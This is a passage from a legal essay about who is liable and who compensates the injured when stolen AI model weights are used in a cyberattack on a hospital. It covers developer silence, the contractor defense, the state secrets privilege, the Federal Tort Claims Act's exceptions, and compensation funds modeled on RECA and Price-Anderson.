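The developer has two good replies. First, the thief might have inferred from a sudden flood of reports that somebody had noticed the theft, so the agency might have told the developer not to change its behavior. Second, the maker may give a report less attention if the developer can't explain that criminals probably have a tool for finding the same flaw. If the maker took eight weeks to fix an ordinary flaw and two to fix an urgent one, an unexplained report on day 20 would have produced a fix on day 76, after the attack.

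### Does the developer have to ask permission?

Under *Mensing*, a developer that needs permission to warn keeps its preemption defense even if it never asks for permission. But the Court reasoned in part that state law had required a safer label, not a discussion with regulators about one. Negligence law requires reasonable care in general, and a reasonable developer with secret information that could save lives might well have asked. Since federal law allows the developer to ask, a claim based on its failure to do so would not require it to break federal law.

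The classification order gives a developer several ways to seek disclosure. People who lawfully hold classified information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believe is improper, and agencies must protect them from retribution. In exceptional cases, an agency can release properly classified information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. In an emergency, it can share secrets with people who have no clearance when necessary to meet an imminent threat to life. An agency could use this emergency power to brief only a few engineers at a software company.

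The agency makes all of these decisions, so the family would have to prove that it would have agreed, and officials might refuse to testify about that. The developer could also cite *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court barred state claims that a company had deceived federal drug regulators. The Court reasoned that relations between an agency and the companies it regulates are a federal matter. The comparison is imperfect, since the family would not be accusing anyone of deceiving the agency, but some judges would be reluctant to let a jury guess what an intelligence official would have said.

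The family may also fault the developer for agreeing to a briefing that would restrict what it could disclose. That argument is weak if the briefing was the only way to learn of the theft. It is stronger if the developer already suspected a theft and accepted the briefing without making sure it could still use what it already knew.

### The contractor defense

A company that works for the government has a separate defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father claimed that the maker should have designed an escape hatch that would open against water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor told the government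 about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Lower courts have adapted this test to cases about missing warnings. *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995) requires that the government used its own judgment in approving the warnings, that the contractor gave the approved warnings, and that the contractor told the government about any danger the government did not know of.

A developer under contract could meet this test if it explained to the agency on day 10 what the model could do to hospitals and the agency decided that nobody should warn them. If the agency thought only about spies, it probably did not approve silence toward hospitals. Developers therefore have a reason to show the agency their most alarming evaluation results.

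The defense would not cover many thefts because they have nothing to do with the developer's government work. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has also limited the defense to military equipment, which might exclude a model that a civilian laboratory uses for research.

The Supreme Court read *Boyle* narrowly in *Hencely v. Fluor* on 22 April 2026. In 2016, a suicide bomber who worked for the military contractor Fluor wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier, at an American base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, 2026). The lower courts ruled for Fluor, but six justices let his suit proceed. They also rejected a broader rule that had protected contractors from most suits over their work in war zones (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

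Lawyers describe the remaining defense slightly differently, and the difference could matter after a theft. Faegre Drinker says *Boyle* applies only where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing the victim complains of. Oyez, a website about the Supreme Court, summarizes the holding as allowing claims when the government "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct. An agency that tells a contractor it may stay quiet has authorized silence without ordering it. The family has the better argument here, because *Boyle* requires a significant conflict between state and federal law, and permission to stay silent does not conflict with a state duty to speak unless speaking would defeat a government policy.

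*Hencely* may help the family more with the security claim. Faegre Drinker notes that Fluor's alleged conduct went against military instructions. A developer that stored weights for the government and ignored the security rules in its contract could not use the contract as a defense. The defense would be much stronger if the government had specified the security measures and the developer had followed them all.

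An older doctrine, from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), seems to have similar limits. It protects contractors who do what the government has validly authorized and directed. GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centers, relied on *Yearsley* when detainees sued over forced cleaning and pay of a dollar a day. Oyez reports that a federal judge in Colorado rejected the defense in 2022 because the immigration agency had not directed or required GEO to force detainees to work or to pay them so little.

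### Secrecy and investors

Securities law lets a listed company delay a filing under Item 1.05 if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, it can be extended by up to another 60 days, but only for national security.

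The Department of Justice's guidelines (2023) set a demanding test that requires officials to ask whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. The department observes that disclosure is dangerous less often than the incident itself, and that prompt disclosure frequently benefits investors, public safety and national security. The family could quote that passage to a jury.

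Skadden (2023) explains that a company that has asked the Attorney General for a delay must still file within the usual four business days if it has not received an answer. The firm therefore advises giving the FBI the facts even before the company has decided whether the incident is material. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay would move the developer's filing deadline from day 21 to day 51, nine days before the attack on the hospital. A second 30-day delay would move it to day 81, after the attack.

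The Attorney General's decision only permits a company to delay notifying investors. It does not forbid the company from calling a software maker, so it does not make a warning impossible under *Mensing*.

SEC Rule 0-6 goes further for classified information. A company must leave it out of its filings and submit a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that the agency is still deciding whether it is. The rule does not cover a theft that the developer found in its own logs and that no agency had the power to classify. Another provision lets agency heads excuse companies that cooperate on national security matters from certain duties concerning accounting records and internal controls, but it does not cover public statements about a theft.

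Neither rule permits the developer to sell its shares at a price it knows is too high. Suppose it plans to raise $5 billion on day 40 and expects its value to fall by 15% when the theft becomes public. The buyers would overpay by about $750 million. If secrecy law prevents the disclosure that securities law requires before such a sale, the developer can obey both laws by postponing the sale. Its executives would also have to keep their own shares.

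A developer that cannot survive without investors' money has a harder choice. It could ask the agency to approve a vague statement, perhaps that a serious security incident has affected an important product. Investors might still sue, claiming the statement was a half-truth. The classification rules would help the developer explain why it omitted details, but they do not require it to take investors' money.

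### Three versions of the theft

The invented case has three versions. In each, the developer knows about the theft by day 10 and warns no one outside the government, and criminals attack the hospital on day 60.

| | Found in the developer's own logs | Learned in a classified briefing | Found in its own logs, then an official asks for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence claim | Survives | Survives only for warnings that reveal no secret, or for failing to ask permission | Survives, though the request is evidence of reasonable care |
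| Security claim | Survives | Survives, but may be hard to prove | Survives |
| Investors' claim over a missed or misleading filing | Survives unless the Attorney General allows a delay | Weak for the omitted secret, stronger if the company sells shares | Survives unless the Attorney General allows a delay |

A developer that discovers the theft on its own should write down everything it knows before the agency replies. If officials later tell the developer the thief's name in confidence, the record will show which facts it was always free to repeat. Without that record, the developer may be unable to separate its own knowledge from the government's, and the family will argue that the developer could have avoided the confusion.

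The case is harder if the developer searches its logs only because of the classified briefing and finds the theft on day 15. The logs belong to the developer, but announcing that someone copied the weights would repeat what the government said in confidence and might reveal that American spies can see the thief's server. A judge could reasonably decide either way. No federal rule prevented the developer from monitoring its own network, so the family might avoid the problem by arguing that competent monitoring would have revealed the theft before the briefing.

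An official's request mostly affects how long silence remains reasonable. If the official asks for two weeks to identify the thief, a jury might well excuse the developer's silence until day 24. The developer would then have to explain its silence for the next 36 days. Its position would be much stronger if it had asked for an extension in writing and found out what the agency was doing to protect hospitals.

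The security claim survives in all three versions because it concerns what the developer did up to day 1, before anyone told it to keep quiet. The developer's best federal defense to that claim would be a contract in which the government chose the security measures. In the briefing version, though, the state secrets privilege may keep the family from obtaining evidence that the theft took place.

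## Who compensates the injured when the theft is a state secret?

The patient's family could have a good claim against the developer and still lose because the government keeps the evidence out of court. Classification rules restrict what people who know a secret may reveal. The *state secrets privilege* also lets the federal government withhold secret evidence from a lawsuit, even one between two private parties. If the privilege ended the case against the developer, the family could try suing the government or asking Congress for money.

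### A secret accident report

In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Three civilian observers were among the dead. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. When the Air Force refused to hand it over, the trial judge treated its negligence as proved and ruled for the widows.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment and set the rules for the privilege. Only the government can claim or waive it. The head of the responsible department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose matters that ought to stay secret for national security. The more a party needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe, but no amount of need can overcome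 a valid claim. The widows' need seemed weak because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members.

The justices upheld the claim without reading the report. The Air Force later declassified it, and the daughter of one of the dead men found a copy in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained nothing about how the secret equipment worked.

Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so the developer cannot use it to hide an embarrassing theft. But the developer could ask the agency to intervene, and an agency that knew of the theft for fifty days and warned nobody might readily agree.

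### How secrecy can end a private lawsuit

In 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 of its crew. Some of their families sued General Dynamics and other contractors, alleging that the ship's Phalanx defense system was defective. They had 2,500 pages of evidence, all of which they said was public. The government intervened, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

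Judge Higginbotham (1992), in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, upheld the dismissal for a federal appeals court. He explained that a case normally continues without the secret evidence, but that courts have ended cases in three situations:

- The plaintiff cannot make out a basic case without the secret.
- The secret would give the defendant a valid defense.
- The subject of the lawsuit is itself a state secret, so any trial would risk revealing it.

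The Stark families lost for the first and third reasons. To prove a defect, they needed to show exactly what the Phalanx was supposed to do against such a missile, but the public documents they had described only its general limits.

The patient's family needs fewer secrets to prove its case, because the model is a commercial product that an expert can test on the hospital's software without learning anything about a weapon. If ordinary police found the weights on a criminal's server, the family might also prove the theft without intelligence files. Its case would still fail for the first reason if the only evidence linking the thief to the attack came from an American spy agency.

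The second reason is more dangerous to the silence claim. If the developer's defense is that a secret order prevented it from warning anyone, it cannot prove that without revealing the order. Higginbotham noted that most courts to discuss this problem would dismiss the case, although his own court had not decided the point. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *In re Sealed Case* (2007) that the defense must be valid, not merely plausible. The family should ask for that test, because a judge who read the order privately might find that it left the developer free to report software flaws.

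The third reason can apply even if every witness tries to be careful. Higginbotham described a libel case in which a court feared that a witness would call one fact unclassified and then decline to discuss another, suggesting that the second was secret. The developer's head of security could give a similar hint by explaining how the company found the intruder but refusing to discuss when the government found out.

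A lawsuit can survive the government's claim of state secrets privilege. The Reporters Committee's *Navy Sinks Lawsuit with State Secrets Claim* (2005) describes a dispute between two companies, Crater and Lucent, over an underwater device for connecting optical fibers. The Navy intervened to stop Crater from obtaining evidence. An appeals court upheld the privilege but ruled that the trial judge should not have dismissed the suit. The Congressional Research Service finds that courts have varied greatly in how readily they dismiss such cases.

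The dispute also suggests that the privilege can reach information in private hands. An agency that could not classify the developer's own logs might still persuade a judge that discussing them in court would endanger national security. So if the developer discovers the theft independently, that does more to protect its freedom to warn people than to protect the family's access to evidence.

### Leaving the loss where it fell

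*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) arose after the Navy canceled a $4.8 billion contract for a stealth aircraft and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors argued that they had failed because the government withheld what it already knew about stealth technology. A court could not test that defense without exposing military secrets, so the U.S. Supreme Court granted neither side relief, and the contractors kept the money.

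The developer would like the same result, because leaving everyone where they stood would leave the family with nothing. But the justices were using their power to shape remedies for government contracts. They described *Reynolds* as a ruling about evidence, under which the trial goes on without the secret material. A defense contractor can also account for the risk of secrecy when it negotiates its payments, while the patient never agreed to do business with anyone in a secret program.

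The leak on day 90 might not solve the family's problem. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his alleged torture at a secret prison. Poland's role was already widely reported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022), the Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege, because the contractors' testimony could amount to official confirmation of what had only been reported. Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the judge could have protected the location with code words and other familiar methods.

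If the developer learned of the theft in a classified briefing, the government would compare the developer's employees to those contractors. The comparison is weaker if the developer discovered the theft on its own, because its engineers would be describing their own network and not confirming anything on the government's behalf.

### Suing the agency that kept quiet

The agency in the invented case also knew about the theft from day 10. The United States can be sued only if it consents, and the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many negligence claims. The Act makes the government liable where a private person would be liable under state law, so the family would again have to show that state law imposed a duty to warn. The family would have to bring its claim to the agency within two years, possibly before the agency's role became public, though courts can extend the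 deadline for reasons of fairness.

The Act also excludes claims based on a *discretionary function*, even if officials abused their discretion. The Tenth Circuit (1997) describes the two-step test courts now use. A judge first asks whether the official had a choice or had to follow a specific rule. If the official had a choice, the judge then asks whether it was the kind of policy judgment Congress meant to protect from second-guessing in court.

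Two groups of people harmed by the American nuclear program discovered how much this exception covers.

The first group mined uranium, much of it for weapons. In 1949, Colorado asked the US Public Health Service to study the miners' health. Its doctors examined volunteers, including Navajo men who spoke no English, and told the miners the examinations were part of a health study but did not warn them about radiation. In *Begay v. United States*, Judge Anderson (1985) explains that the researchers stayed silent to keep the mine owners' cooperation and the miners in the study. By 1959, the results showed more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the researchers still gave no warning.

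Officials had strong grounds for concern from the beginning, although Anderson wrote that they had not known the extent of the danger during the study. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* records that American officials knew about the high lung cancer rates among Czech and German miners, and that early measurements found even more radon in western American mines than in the European ones.

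The miners' claims failed anyway. A regulation let the Surgeon General decide when releasing research results was in the public interest, and the court held that choosing not to warn was a protected use of that discretion. Anderson agreed with the trial judge that the case "cries out for redress" but wrote that redress had to come from Congress.

The second group lived downwind of the Nevada test site, where the government exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs between 1951 and 1962. Nearly 1,200 people sued over some 500 deaths and injuries. They complained that officials had not monitored the fallout properly or told residents enough about it. The trial judge heard 24 sample claims and ruled for the plaintiffs on nine. He found that officials had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

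In *Allen v. United States*, Judge Logan (1987) reversed those nine awards. Officials had a general duty to protect health, but Congress had left them to decide how, and nobody had identified a specific safety procedure that the staff ignored. So it did not matter whether the plans were careless. Judge McKay reluctantly agreed with the result and called the Act "largely a false promise" except for minor accidents and perhaps some medical malpractice.

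An agency that delayed a warning about stolen weights so it could watch the thief would have an even easier argument, because it would be weighing hospital safety against an intelligence operation. Logan also rejected the idea that officials lose their immunity by failing to consider a danger. The family would have a much stronger case if a regulation had required the agency to report known software flaws to the software's makers within ten days and an employee had forgotten to do so.

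Some such cases survive the government's early attempts to have them dismissed. In *Prescott v. United States* (1992), Judge Norris refused to dismiss radiation claims by 220 people who had worked at the Nevada test site. The court required the government to prove that the discretionary function exception applied.

### Why the anthrax case ended differently

After Florida's highest court recognized a duty to secure the anthrax, Robert Stevens's widow had two years to gather evidence. The government then invoked the discretionary-function exception and the exception for assault and battery.

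The second exception covers attacks by federal employees. In its 2011 motion, the United States argued that locks and cameras would not have stopped a scientist who was allowed to handle anthrax. The only useful precautions, it said, were in how the laboratory hired and supervised its staff, and the exception bars claims about those decisions when an employee commits the attack. But the government accepted that its position would be different if it had owed the public a duty of protection and had left a loaded rifle where the public could take it.

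That concession would help the family if outsiders copied the weights from a badly protected government network. The assault exception would probably not apply, because neither the thieves nor the people who attacked the hospital worked for the government. The family would still have to overcome the discretionary-function exception, perhaps by showing that staff had broken a specific security rule. The family therefore has a better chance with a claim about the government's security than with one about its silence.

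The $2.5 million settlement left both exceptions undecided. ProPublica reports that the settlement kept a large collection of documents about the biological weapons program from the public and required the widow's lawyers to return all protected papers. Secrecy can therefore help a plaintiff whose case lasts long enough, because the government may prefer to pay rather than face a public trial.

### The intelligence agencies' own duty to warn

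Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, gives American intelligence agencies a duty to warn when they obtain credible and specific information about an impending threat to intentionally kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. They must warn the intended victim, American or not, or those responsible for protecting the victim.

The directive has several exceptions. An agency need not warn people who already know of the threat, people at risk only because they have joined an armed conflict, or people it reasonably believes are terrorists or violent criminals. It can also stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. It is also excused if it has no reasonable way to deliver the warning.

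The theft on day 1 would not trigger this duty, because nobody had yet threatened a particular hospital. Suppose an agency intercepts a message naming the hospital on day 55. If the criminals only want a ransom, the agency could say they did not intend to kill or injure anyone. If they plainly intended to, the family could argue that the directive left officials no choice about warning the hospital, which would help the family at the first step of the Tort Claims Act test. The agency would answer that deciding whether a warning would endanger its sources requires the kind of judgment the Act protects.

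A victim's family might not learn whether an intelligence agency had considered a warning. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, press-freedom groups asked American intelligence agencies for records about whether the agencies had known of a threat to him and tried to warn him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that such records existed. A State Department spokesman had said that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance, but a federal appeals court held in *Knight First Amendment Institute v. CIA* (2021) that this statement did not oblige the intelligence agencies to answer. The groups sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which could have given them records but not compensation.

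### EternalBlue and the hospitals

The closest digital precedent is the theft of EternalBlue, a hacking tool, from the National Security Agency (NSA). The tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools in August 2016. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

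On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

The NSA's private notice was the kind of warning that the patient's family says the developer should have given. Many hospitals still had not installed the fix 59 days after it became available, nine days longer than the developer stayed silent in the invented case. That supports the developer's argument that a warning might not have saved the patient. But machines with the fix were protected from EternalBlue, so the notice probably prevented a good deal of harm. A similar notice would have been less effective against a stolen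 model, which could go on finding flaws after Microsoft had fixed the first one.

The English hospitals had little prospect of compensation from the NSA. The Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and the US Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the exclusion applies to injuries suffered abroad even if the carelessness happened in the United States. An American hospital would not have faced that exclusion, but a court would probably treat the decision to keep a software flaw for spying as a protected policy choice. The NSA has also never publicly confirmed that it lost the tool, so the state secrets privilege could have blocked the evidence.

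### A fund for people who cannot sue

Congress did eventually compensate the fallout victims and uranium miners. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 included an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the tests, $75,000 to on-site participants, and $100,000 to uranium miners. Claimants did not have to prove negligence or show that radiation had caused their illness. A downwinder, for example, needed only to have lived in a listed area for long enough during the tests and to have developed a listed disease.

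The program depended on Congress to renew it. In September 2021, the WISE Uranium Project's *Compensation of Navajo Uranium Miners* listed bills to improve the payments. It also reports that Navajo Nation President Jonathan Nez asked Congress to extend the program beyond 2022. Congress extended it by two years, then let it lapse in June 2024. By then it had awarded more than $2.6 billion to over 40,000 claimants. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payments for downwinders and test participants to $100,000, and added people who had lived near certain nuclear waste sites. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

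A similar fund would spare the patient's family from proving that the developer had a duty to warn or that a warning would have worked. Deciding who qualified would be the hard part. Fallout landed in known places at known times, and the likely victims had one of a short list of diseases, but an attack with a stolen model could happen anywhere and may look like any other cyberattack. Congress could let an official with a security clearance read the intelligence files and approve claims, but the thief might learn from each payment that American spies had traced an attack.

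Congress could avoid that problem by covering everyone killed or injured by a cyberattack on a hospital, whatever tools the criminals used. Suppose such attacks kill 100 patients in a year and ten of those deaths involve the stolen model. At $500,000 per death, the fund would pay $50 million instead of $5 million, but nobody would have to prove or reveal the theft. Another advantage is that the remaining ninety families, who did nothing to deserve less, would receive the same payment.

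A taxpayer-funded program makes more sense for nuclear fallout than for stolen weights, because the government itself exploded the bombs. If a private developer guarded its model badly or hid the theft, public payments would relieve it of the cost of compensating the injured. Congress could let the fund recover money from the developer, but the fund's lawyers would face the same problems of proof and secrecy as the family.

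Insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's would put the cost on developers from the beginning. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses.

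If AI developers had to pay in this way for harm caused by one another's stolen models, they would have good reason to demand better security across the industry. They might also insist on prompt reports, since a concealed theft could cost all of them money. But the United States has more than ninety power reactors, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Six developers would each have to promise about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear pool, and some might be unable to pay after a disaster that also frightened their investors.

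The nuclear scheme would need other changes too. It excludes claims arising from an act of war, and a similar exclusion could leave hospitals unpaid if a foreign government used the stolen model. Investigators usually know which reactor has failed, but a hospital may never find out whose model the criminals used. A pool that covered all serious AI-assisted attacks would avoid part of that problem, although developers with good security would object to paying for attacks that had nothing to do with stolen weights.

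Congress would have to set up such a pool before a theft, but it could create a fund afterwards. The uranium miners' experience is a reason not to rely on a later fund. In 1959 the government's own study showed excess lung cancer deaths among the miners, but Congress did not offer them compensation until 1990.
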